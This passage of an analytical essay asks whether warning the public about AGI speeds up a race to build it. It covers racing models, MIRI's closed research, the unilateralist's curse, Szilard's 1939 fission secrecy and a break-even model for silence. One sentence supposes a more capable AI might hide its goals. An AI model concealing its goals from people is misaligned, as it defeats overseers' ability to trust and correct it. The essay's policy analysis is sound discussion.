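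Russell raised the prize of AGI as a source of danger because people who believe in it find it hard to slow down. Describing that belief without endorsing it is safer than announcing that AGI will make its owner supreme. It still carries some risk, because a listener who learns that his rivals believe in the prize has reason to expect them to hurry.

Russell had been more explicit in a pre-trial deposition in December 2025, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* describes. He thought humanity would accept an extinction risk of about one in 100 million a year, and said that many leading experts and company heads gave estimates nowhere near that low. He also said that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told him that "they were in a race that they couldn't pull out of". If Russell's account of this private conversation is accurate, Hassabis is in much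 the same position as a team in Armstrong's model, fully aware of the danger and constrained by what others will do. The judge noticed that Musk was in a similar position, and called it ironic that he was creating a company in the same field despite these risks.

### Governments that heard the danger

Warnings have also produced caution, as intended. In March 2023 Russell and many others signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most advanced AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That autumn, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. At a summit at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging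 AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes that month.

ChatGPT had already alarmed many politicians, so the warnings were not the only cause of these gains. But a product that writes essays doesn't by itself suggest extinction, so someone had to explain the connection. Some of the gains were also fragile. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security", and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though both continued to test models.

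In 2026, Congress began to consider stronger measures. Transformer reported that by early December its members had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models, one of which would also allow limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow. None had become law. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Axios reported that Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed the call. All four are among the people whom the attention hazard is supposed to have set racing. It is easy to endorse a slowdown that hasn't started, but their position also fits what *Racing to Ruin* predicts for firms that see a high risk of disaster and would stop only if their rivals did.

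In Armstrong's model, a legal minimum for safety can make disaster less likely even if the teams' enmity doesn't change. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If a law requires both teams to choose at least 0.8, the runner-up can no longer cut enough corners to overtake. The leader can then choose almost complete safety and still win, which brings the chance of disaster close to zero. If the leader did only the legal minimum, the chance would be 20%. But if the runner-up is in another country and the law binds only the leader, a leader that does the legal minimum can lose to a runner-up with safety just below 0.6. The chance of disaster is then about 40%, half of what it was without the law, but the country that passed the law has lost the race.

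A government that believes in a decisive prize won't accept that outcome, so it will probably want its rivals bound too. A RAND report from December 2025, which eWeek summarises, treats the competition for AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by speeding up, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both slowed down. It found that the incentives favour acceleration until the competitors have ways to coordinate, based on a shared understanding of AGI's global risks. They can't share that understanding unless somebody explains the risks to them all.

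## What silence could achieve and what it cost

Governments can't coordinate against a danger that nobody has explained to them, so people who keep quiet about AGI make coordination less likely, even if they also avoid starting a race. How much harm their silence did depends partly on how quiet they were, and the AI-risk community was less quiet than you'd expect from its worry about attention hazards.

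The Singularity Institute held public conferences, the Singularity Summits, Yudkowsky published his arguments on open websites, and anybody could buy Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a bookshop. MIRI wrote in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that it had always done much more outreach than a typical mathematics research group. It estimated that outreach, persuasion and field-building made up a large majority of the research activity that concern about AGI had inspired worldwide.

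Much of that effort went into drawing other researchers into the field, though, and people were often selective about their audiences. When AI researchers met in Puerto Rico in January 2015 with people who worried about AGI, the organisers kept reporters out so that everyone could talk candidly. Karnofsky waited for podcasts to invite him. The silence people now remember was mostly a failure to address voters and officials.

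Fear of an attention hazard was only one reason for silence. Bostrom points out that some subjects attract crackpots, and that serious academics may avoid them for fear of looking like crackpots themselves. An academic who hoped for tenure in 2010 therefore had a good reason not to discuss superintelligence on television, even if doing so wouldn't have made anyone want to build it. Karnofsky worried about distortion, and wrote in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* that shouting slogans about AI could do more harm than good, if only because people would come to associate the subject with being annoying. Others didn't want AI safety to become the cause of one political party, as climate change had in the United States.

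Some people also stayed silent because they expected the public not to listen. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *Time* for a moratorium on training more powerful AI. He later said he had assumed the idea had no popular support until friends told him that people outside the technology industry were open to it. All these motives lead to silence, so attributing all of the silence to the hazard exaggerates both the good and the harm that worrying about it did.

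### MIRI's closed research

MIRI's best-known act of secrecy concerned a different hazard. In 2018 the institute announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay inside MIRI unless somebody decided to release them. It was studying how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and it couldn't predict whether its insights would also help people build more powerful systems.

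MIRI explained the problem with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't speed up any calculation, so its discoverer could safely tell everyone. Probability theory alone can't sort photographs of cats, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning that can. If MIRI's results were more like probability theory, publishing them might speed up AGI many years later.

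In Bostrom's terms, MIRI was guarding against idea and data hazards, in which the harm comes from information that other people don't yet have. It didn't hide the warning about AGI, and said in the same announcement that it was in a hurry to reduce existential risk.

MIRI also had practical reasons for the policy. It thought its researchers would make faster progress if they didn't have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders, who would probably get little from them. Researchers at closed retreats also reported that they could think more freely because they no longer flinched from ideas that might have dangerous uses.

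### Why one speaker can undo everyone else's silence

Keeping quiet about AGI does little good if other people go on talking about it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) considers several people who want only the common good and can each take a step that affects everyone, and shows that if each acts on their own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is best for the group. The person who goes ahead tends to be the one who most underrates the harm. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

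For example, suppose five writers are each considering whether to publish a vivid essay about AGI's power. On some scale of benefit, the essay's true value is −2, so it would do harm. The writers can't observe this value, and they estimate it at −5, −3, −2, −1 and +1. Their average estimate is right, and four stay silent, but the one who estimated +1 publishes.

The problem gets worse as more people become able to publish. If each of *n* writers has a 20% chance of mistaking a harmful essay for a useful one, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

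$$1 - 0.8^n$$

This is 20% for one writer, 67% for five and 99% for twenty.

In the journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. If the five writers followed a majority vote, they would publish the harmful essay only about 6% of the time. But the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose the essay would do good, and each writer has a 20% chance of thinking it harmful. A majority vote would publish it 94% of the time, but if every writer had a veto, it would appear only 33% of the time. A community that let its most worried member decide would therefore suppress most of its useful warnings.

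There are other reasons to be careful with the principle. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Zach Freitas-Groff's *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform by instinct about as much as they should, in which case a deliberate rule would overcorrect. The arithmetic also assumes that people make mistakes independently. Members of the AI-risk community read the same essays and talked to each other, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. That makes a lone publisher less likely, but also a majority vote less reliable.

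Even partial silence can also reduce an attention hazard, whereas a single leak can ruin a secret. Public attention builds up with each speech and book, so it still makes some difference if four writers out of five stay silent. How much depends on who the fifth is. After Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter, the discretion of a hundred less famous people had very little effect.

### Szilard's campaign to keep fission secret

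In 1939 a group of nuclear physicists tried to organise a collective silence. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed the attempt from their letters and cables in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Leo Szilard, who later that year drafted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, led the attempt. He had wanted something like it since 1935, when he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which was true of the versions he was then considering.

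In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium nuclei could split when neutrons struck them. A chain reaction would be possible if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. Szilard raised the need for secrecy with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions. People who argue about AGI often disagree in the same way about what caution requires.

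On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was one of the few that could do the crucial experiment. According to his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the matter privately, and publish nothing if fission did release neutrons and a chain reaction looked possible. He also told Joliot that a cable might follow. Fermi wrote to Joliot two days later and mentioned that he was also working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

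Szilard and his friends still hoped to hide how many neutrons each fission released, which would determine whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay Columbia's papers. Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled Paris proposing that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to prove who had made a discovery first, but that the journals delay printing them. Under the plan, cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion. The main agreement still missing was France's.

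Joliot refused, cabling on 7 April that his opinion was "to publish now". He believed in open international science, but he and his colleagues also had practical reasons. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If other teams published first, the French might struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they expected long before any bomb. They doubted that anyone could keep privately circulated papers from the Germans and the Soviets. They had also seen an American news release that wrongly reported that the Washington group had beaten them to their discovery.

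The unilateralist's curse explains part of this, because the French thought a bomb was less likely than Szilard did. Joliot also feared that others would publish if he didn't. A pact of silence can therefore fail if its members don't trust each other to keep it, even when they agree about the danger.

On 22 April Joliot's team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Britain, George Thomson read it and decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French results set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

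### The secrets that physicists did keep

Szilard had more success in 1940, when he concentrated on individual papers. He withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons down. When Szilard suggested hiding this result, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, eventually asked him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption wrongly and gave up on it. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough. Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner had not realised that it did.

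In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step on the same route because they hadn't noticed its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them, and within weeks the committee controlled what American journals published on the subject. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official American history of the bomb, calls this arrangement very successful and emphasises that it was purely voluntary.

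Weart suggests that publishing the carbon result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but Germany had other obstacles to building a bomb. Hitler's advisers expected one to take too long to matter. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), the historian adds that Werner Heisenberg was very unclear about how much fissile material a bomb would need.

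The physicists had several advantages that people worried about AGI lacked. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office. By June 1940 France was falling, which persuaded people to accept censorship they would have opposed six months earlier. Breit also planned to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates, so the physicists would still get credit.

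The physicists were mainly hiding specific results, such as carbon's absorption of neutrons. In this respect their secrecy resembles MIRI's closed research. Keeping quiet about AGI's power is more like trying to stop people from saying that uranium might explode. An American news service had already put that possibility in a headline by February 1939.

### What Flyorov noticed

Trying to hide something can also draw attention to it, as Bostrom warned. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

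The American physicists' censorship was itself a clue to their secret work. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, kept trying to follow uranium research during the war. According to the biographical entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that articles on the subject had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that other countries had classified the work because they were building a bomb. He wrote to leading scientists and officials, and in April 1942 to Stalin.

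The story probably exaggerates the effect of the missing papers. The New York Review of Books noted in a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* that it isn't clear Flyorov's letter would have made a difference by itself. In his interview, Holloway says a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, six months before the letter to Stalin. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap.

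By the time Stalin ordered a research project in September 1942, he had also heard about German work. He made the project a crash programme only after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima. His physicists already knew, without Flyorov telling them, that a bomb might be possible. Two of them had calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium would be enough, relying on an article that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published in 1940 after wondering whether he should.

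Flyorov could draw his conclusion because a steady flow of papers had suddenly stopped. People who say little about a subject from the beginning leave no such gap, so their silence is harder to detect than a later withdrawal. MIRI took the riskier course by announcing its secrecy, since any reader could infer that it hoped to find something valuable. But there is no obvious sign that anyone sped up work on AI as a result.

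### Who hears about AGI anyway

When cautious people keep quiet, the public and officials lose more information than would-be builders do. An ambitious programmer can find the idea of AGI in science fiction, technical papers or Kurzweil's books, as Legg did. Hassabis, who was trying to build AGI at the time, reportedly told Musk that a rogue AI could follow him to Mars. A finance minister is much less likely to look for the idea and depends on someone to explain it.

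Silence also changes who explains AGI to the public. Film studios, futurists and companies looking for staff had their own reasons to describe immensely powerful machines, and would have kept doing so whatever MIRI decided. If only the cautious speakers go quiet, the public still hears about AGI's power but hears less about why building it might be a mistake. Silence can therefore encourage the competition frame it is meant to prevent.

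### What people lost by waiting

When MIRI listed the drawbacks of closed research, it expected to have more trouble attracting and judging recruits, to get less useful criticism from outsiders and to give other researchers less help. It also expected donors to find it harder to tell whether its work deserved support. It thought these drawbacks would be substantial. A field that hides its basic concern from the public has similar drawbacks, because students won't choose to work on a problem they have never heard of.

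Silence may harm policymaking more than research, since a few specialists can study AI safety in private but can't pass laws by themselves. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. If officials had learned about the problem in 2013, they could have spent the decade hiring experts and working out what to test, without having to regulate anything yet.

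Silence could also plausibly reduce trust, though this is harder to measure and nobody seems to have done so. People who learn that experts worried privately for years may reasonably wonder what else the experts are keeping to themselves. They may be more suspicious still if some of those experts now have stakes in AI companies.

Karnofsky defended the warnings by imagining a world where no one had tried to raise awareness, with almost no awareness of the major risks and almost no community working on them. He thought that world would be worse on balance, even though it might have more time before dangerous AI arrived. He was hardly a neutral judge, since he had spent years helping to build that community. He was also comparing the real world with total silence, while most advocates of discretion wanted something in between, such as telling researchers but not the public.

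By 2023 MIRI, the institute most associated with discretion, had changed course. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote that policy and communications would probably become higher priorities than research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and it wanted to explain its views to a broad audience. One commenter had hoped for this "for a while". Another predicted that MIRI would fail to gain much political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. The newsletter Transformer has since published an argument that the AI safety movement needs "normies", or ordinary people.

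Yudkowsky conceded that he might have been wrong to assume that nobody would support a halt, and came close to calling the earlier neglect of the public a mistake. Bourgon explained the change differently, saying that ChatGPT and other developments had made governments and the public more willing to discuss extinction. If he is right, the public's interest in 2023 doesn't show that a campaign in 2010 would have worked. People probably never could have done some of the preparation they now regret missing.

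### A break-even test

The case for silence depends on whether the time it saves is worth more than the preparation it prevents. Let *m* be the number of months by which AI sped up through events that people link to public warnings, and *k* the share of that speed-up that would not have happened without the warnings. Let *s* be the share of this counterfactual acceleration that silence would really have prevented. Finally, let *b* be the value of the lost preparation, measured as the number of extra months before AGI that would make up for it. Silence is then justified if

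$$s \cdot k \cdot m > b$$

For illustration, if *m* is 12, *k* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.5, silence saves three months. It is worthwhile only if those months are worth more than the preparation lost.

Three months can be easy to outweigh. Suppose that AGI is *T* months away and that public warnings increase the amount of useful preparation done each month by a fraction *g*. The warnings then add as much preparation as *b* = *gT* extra months without them would. If AGI is 60 months away, warnings that increase preparation by 5% add the equivalent of three months, and warnings that double it add the equivalent of 60.

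The next table varies one quantity at a time and keeps the others at *m* = 12, *k* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.5, with AGI 60 months away.

| Quantity | Low value | High value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m*, speed-up linked to warnings | 6 months | 24 months | Silence saves 1.5 to 6 months |
| *k*, share due to warnings | 0.25 | 0.75 | Silence saves 1.5 to 4.5 months |
| *s*, share silence would prevent | 0.05 | 0.75 | Silence saves 0.3 to 4.5 months |
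| *g*, extra preparation from warnings | 1% | 100% | Silence costs 0.6 to 60 months |

The value of the lost preparation matters most because it could plausibly range from almost nothing to several years. Even perfect silence (*s* = *k* = 1) would save only 12 months, less than the lost preparation is worth if warnings increase preparation by more than 20%.

The weakest term on the other side of the inequality is *s*. If a single essay could do all the damage and five writers each had a 20% chance of publishing by mistake, *s* would be the chance that all five stayed silent, about 0.33. With twenty writers it would be about 0.01. Attention builds up more gradually than that, so the real figure should be higher, but some people learn about AGI from Kurzweil or Hassabis, which lowers it again.

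MIRI's account of research gives the best reason to think that *b* might be small. The institute believed that its work had to proceed in sequence, because some confusions could be cleared up only after others. If so, ten times as many researchers wouldn't make progress ten times as fast, and an extra month would be worth more than one would estimate from headcount alone. But preparation can also gain time. If informed officials pass a law that slows AI down by three months, they make up for all the time that silence would have saved in the first example.

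Silence could have kept able recruits away in the early years, though those years are often thought to be the best case for it because hardly anyone in power would have listened. When only a dozen people are working on a problem, one more adds about 8% to the workforce. If AGI were 60 months away and the recruit were as productive as the others, that would add the equivalent of five months of the original group's work, and more if AGI were further off.

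Narrower forms of restraint do better on this test. If Yudkowsky had declined to introduce DeepMind's founders to Thiel, he would have withheld help from people building AGI without depriving the public of any warning. He might not have delayed them by much, but *b* would have been close to zero.

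## Whether the hazard ended when AI's power became public

The harm a warning does as an attention hazard depends on how much attention it adds. When Shane Legg told about 50 people at Birkbeck in 2009 how somebody might build AGI, hardly anyone else was giving such talks. The same talk in late 2026 would compete for attention with products that more than a billion people use, the companies that advertise them, and the profits that investors expect from them. If these supply nearly all the attention AGI gets, the hazard has ended, because another warning would add very little.

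In 2010, Peter Thiel's $2.25 million mattered to DeepMind because few other investors would have considered investing in the company. On 19 November 2026, investors bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was about 36,000 times Thiel's investment, and Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. After such a large and public sale, fund managers probably don't need safety campaigners to tell them that AI might be valuable.

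Most Americans have also noticed the risks. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of US adults held that view in its October poll, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Another warning is therefore unlikely to introduce the typical American to the subject. But people can say they are somewhat concerned about human survival without believing that AGI is near or that its first owner would dominate everyone else.

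The same argument implies that if products have made AI's dangers as obvious as its power, warnings now have little effect, whether good or bad. Some forum critics of the AI-safety movement think so. One points out that *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* spread the idea of dangerous superintelligence long ago, and suspects the Pope and the UN would have spoken up about AI anyway once they saw what chatbots could do. Another thinks leading scientists already knew the arguments about risk and took them seriously only when the models impressed them.

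Both critics may be partly right, but AI products demonstrate AI's power much better than its dangers. Using a helpful chatbot doesn't teach anyone that a more capable one might hide its goals. The hazardous part of the warning was that AI could be powerful, and products now make that public, but someone still has to explain the dangers.

### What silence would save now

The break-even test for silence now needs different inputs. Let *m*, the speed-up linked to warnings, stay at 12 months. Products and profits would now cause nearly all of that anyway, so let *k*, the warnings' share, fall to 0.02. Plenty of other people would go on talking, so let *s*, the part of that share which silence would prevent, fall to 0.1. Silence then saves

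$$0.1 \times 0.02 \times 12 = 0.024 \text{ months}$$

or about 17 hours. If AGI is 24 months away, warnings make up for those hours by increasing useful preparation by just 0.1%.

These inputs are guesses, but if warnings increase preparation by 1%, staying silent is better only if *s* · *k* is more than ten times as large as assumed here. Silence could also be better if warnings didn't increase preparation, or reduced it by turning people against the subject.

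The calculation gives a different result for information that few other people would supply. The table again assumes that AGI is 24 months away, and all its values are illustrative.

| What the cautious person withholds | *m* | *k* | *s* | Months saved | Extra preparation that would outweigh this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A public warning in late 2026 | 12 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.1% |
| A private briefing for a minister whom nobody else will brief | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.3% |
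| An unpublished idea for training models faster | 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 10% |

One conversation with the minister could do more harm than a whole public campaign if the minister responded by starting a national AGI programme. It's hard to see how a single briefing could add 3.3% to the world's preparation unless the minister took the danger seriously and had real influence over what other countries did. The training idea is an idea hazard or a data hazard, depending on how much detail it includes, and it would remain one no matter how many people used chatbots.

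### Which claims became obvious, and when

The hazard can't have ended on a single date, because a warning about AGI contains several claims and people came to believe them at different times.

The claim that AGI is possible reached a few rich companies first. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook tried to, DeepMind's founders were open about wanting to build AGI. OpenAI's launch at the end of 2015 showed AI researchers that rich people would pay them to pursue the same goal. Most other people were unmoved. One journalist who attended an effective altruism conference in 2015 wrote an article criticising the participants' preoccupation with AI. He later explained that if AI was such a big deal, he would have expected computer scientists, banks and insurers to be responding already. By 2026 he thought it was extremely obvious that he had been wrong.

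OpenAI's language model GPT-3 provided better evidence in 2020, but experts disagreed about what it meant. In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls changing his mind sometime during the pandemic, once he saw evidence that a generative AI revolution was imminent. People ridiculed him and told him that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. He accepted a position at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety, so at least one distinguished scientist joined a leading laboratory because of what he had seen AI do.

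ChatGPT reached far more people in November 2022 than talk about AI had, because they could try it for themselves. Bostrom had already discussed AI on Joe Rogan's podcast, and Yudkowsky on Sam Harris's, but neither appearance led to a rush like the one after ChatGPT's release.

People who follow AI for a living still disagree about whether AGI is near, even though the agents of 2025 and 2026, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, have probably done more than any earlier product to make it look close. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Two weeks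 later, in a debate on Patel's show, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation.

Public AI products have done least to support the most hazardous claim, that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage. If anything, the market so far is evidence against it. The best downloadable models come from China and are only some months behind the leading American ones, so being ahead hasn't stopped rivals from following. People who believe the claim reply that this will change once AI can rapidly improve itself. Nobody can test that by using a chatbot, so people's opinions still depend heavily on whom they trust. Telling a government in 2026 that the first country to build AGI will rule the others may well add to the hazard.

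Beliefs about how to reach AGI spread one step at a time. GPT-3 led many people in the industry to believe that bigger models would keep getting better. By 2026, attention had moved to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The idea is public, but people disagree about how far it has progressed. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In a November interview, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, The News International reported. Companies also keep many of their methods secret, so an outsider who works out a promising next step can still tell them something they don't know.

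After each of the earlier candidate dates, people who worried about AI founded another laboratory. OpenAI followed Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic followed GPT-3. After ChatGPT, Musk founded xAI and Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence. But Musk, Sutskever and Anthropic's founders were already building or funding AI, so they knew by 2020 at the latest that AGI might be possible. OpenAI is the best evidence that the hazard outlasted 2014, because fear of AI helped persuade Altman to co-found it and Musk to fund it.

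### Whether safety recruits still speed AI up

Warnings might also speed up AI development by drawing people into AI safety. In late 2026 the AI-safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic wrote that it was an especially good time to encourage smart friends to switch to the field. Some of those friends could end up making AI more powerful, by changing jobs again or by having useful ideas.

People in the field were already arguing about this in 2021. In *AMA*, an online question session he held that spring after leaving OpenAI, Paul Christiano listed five ways his research might turn out to have been bad for the long-term future, roughly from most to least plausible. The last was that his alignment work would significantly hasten dangerous AI. He reasoned that even if he tried full-time to push AI forward, he would be a small part of that effort, but that he was a much larger part of the safety work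 that would go undone if AI moved faster. He also thought people often exaggerated how much they could change the world by accident.

One reply, apparently by Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI-measurement organisation METR, questioned these proportions. It argued that if safety researchers were broadly right about AI, they were probably also right about some important things that the rest of the field had surprisingly wrong. They might therefore contribute as much to progress as a much larger share of the field. It also said that Christiano sometimes seemed to overestimate how obvious things were to other machine-learning researchers.

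This prediction has held up fairly well. Christiano helped pioneer training AI on human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, became one of the leading AI companies.

In 2026, two participants in a forum discussion argued over whether the same thing would happen again. One thought that Barnes had been right about 2021 but that conditions had changed. Back then, most machine-learning researchers didn't take AGI seriously. People from AI safety did a fairly small share of all capabilities work, but a considerably larger share of the capabilities work by people who believed in AGI, so they ended up helping to create the AGI laboratories. Now that the idea of AGI was common at the laboratories and among many researchers, this participant expected that one more person talked into AI safety by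 a friend would speed up capabilities much less. The participant admitted that the matter wasn't clear-cut and asked for better arguments or data.

The critic replied that how people came to believe in AGI matters more than the belief itself. Many researchers now discuss AGI because it has become respectable, and the critic argued that they will be much worse at thinking about what comes next than people who think for themselves. Those independent thinkers speed up advanced AI by laying out a conceptual roadmap, and many of them then work on it. The critic gave the example of Anthropic, whose staff took superintelligence and recursive self-improvement significantly more seriously than most researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did. The critic thought this helped Anthropic catch up from very far behind.

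The critic also thought Barnes was now underestimating how much METR speeds AI up, and wanted to count helping to create AGI laboratories as capabilities work. By that measure, the safety community had done a very significant share of the past decade's capabilities work, and estimates that left out this help would be badly wrong.

Some invented numbers illustrate the disagreement. Suppose that in 2021 only 200 of 10,000 AI researchers believed in AGI, and that 50 of the 200 came from AI safety. Those 50 were 0.5% of the field but 25% of the people who might have started an AGI laboratory. One more believer would have increased the group of 200 by 0.5%. If 5,000 researchers believe in AGI now, one more increases their number by only 0.02%. But suppose that only 200 of the 5,000 think about AGI independently. A recruit who does so increases that group by 0.5%, as much as a new believer would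 have increased the 2021 group.

The critic's distinction is useful, but Anthropic is weak evidence for it. Its founders had been leaders at OpenAI, and that experience could explain much of their success, whatever they believed about superintelligence. The claim about OpenAI also quickly became outdated. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's researchers may not all share this outlook, but superintelligence can hardly be an embarrassing subject at a company whose leaders publish plans for limiting it.

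Data on what recruits do next mostly support the view of the participant who thinks the danger has faded. MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring safety researchers with mentors, found that 49% of its alumni were working on aligning or controlling AI, 29% were researching alignment independently and 1.4% were working on capabilities. Someone from MATS has since given a lower ratio of eight alumni in safety jobs for every one in capabilities, based on data that follow alumni over time.

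Even that ratio looks good in a field with, say, 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If 80 alumni go into safety and 10 into capabilities, they increase the safety workforce by 8% and the capabilities workforce by 0.1%. But the critic is worried about a few unusually original people, whose influence a headcount doesn't measure. If one of the ten who went into capabilities plans the next generation of models, she could matter more than the other nine together. Counting this way also assumes that alignment research never makes AI more useful, and Christiano's career suggests that it sometimes does.

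In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) argues that recruitment has large and predictable effects on careers. She works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which funds such recruitment. In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, and asked what had most influenced their careers. Without prompting, 60% listed a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. Yudkowsky's writing appeared on 11% of the lists and Bostrom's on 4%. The 60% is probably too high, because respondents knew who was asking and the team found some of them through organisations that do this kind of recruitment.

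80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites the same funder's research to argue that the field would have grown much less from the rise of chatbots alone. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, and a fifth of the people in the 2023 survey named it as an influence, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The claim that outreach reliably changes careers seems to conflict with the community's assumption that one more speaker makes no difference. Both can be true if products convince people that AI matters and recruiters then influence what they do about it. Adam Kaufman, one of the researchers whose stories Bergal tells, knew from an early age that superintelligence would be frightening, but assumed that nobody would build it in his lifetime. As language models improved, he became more convinced that the problem was urgent. The people around him at Harvard's AI-safety group made him seriously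 consider working on it, and he now does so at Redwood Research.

Bergal acknowledges that she partly cherry-picked these stories, and none of them is about someone who moved into capabilities work. She mentions that recruitment could do harm, for example by misrepresenting important ideas or empowering the wrong people, but doesn't discuss whether it speeds up AI development.

In a related forum discussion, one participant argued that if recruiters are responsible for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, their work has probably been strongly harmful so far. A defender replied, much as Karnofsky had, that recruiters should then also get credit for the whole movement to prevent catastrophes. The defender expected any future acceleration to be much smaller than in the past because so many other people and so much money had gone into AI. That seems right for the average recruit, but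 it is less reassuring about a future recruit like Altman, since both funders and founders can have effects far above the average.

### The fear that outreach had succeeded too soon

Public attention could also make later warnings less persuasive, even if it doesn't speed AI up. In 2023, when prominent scientists and chief executives had begun to endorse warnings about extinction, a forum post suggested that efforts to raise awareness "may have been too successful too soon". Its author leaned towards thinking that AI capable of threatening humanity was 15 to 40 years away. In that case, people would hear urgent warnings about extinction and then see mostly benefits, along with some lesser harms. By 2028, the alarm of 2023 would look silly, and leaders who had staked their reputations on it would be harder to persuade as the real danger approached.

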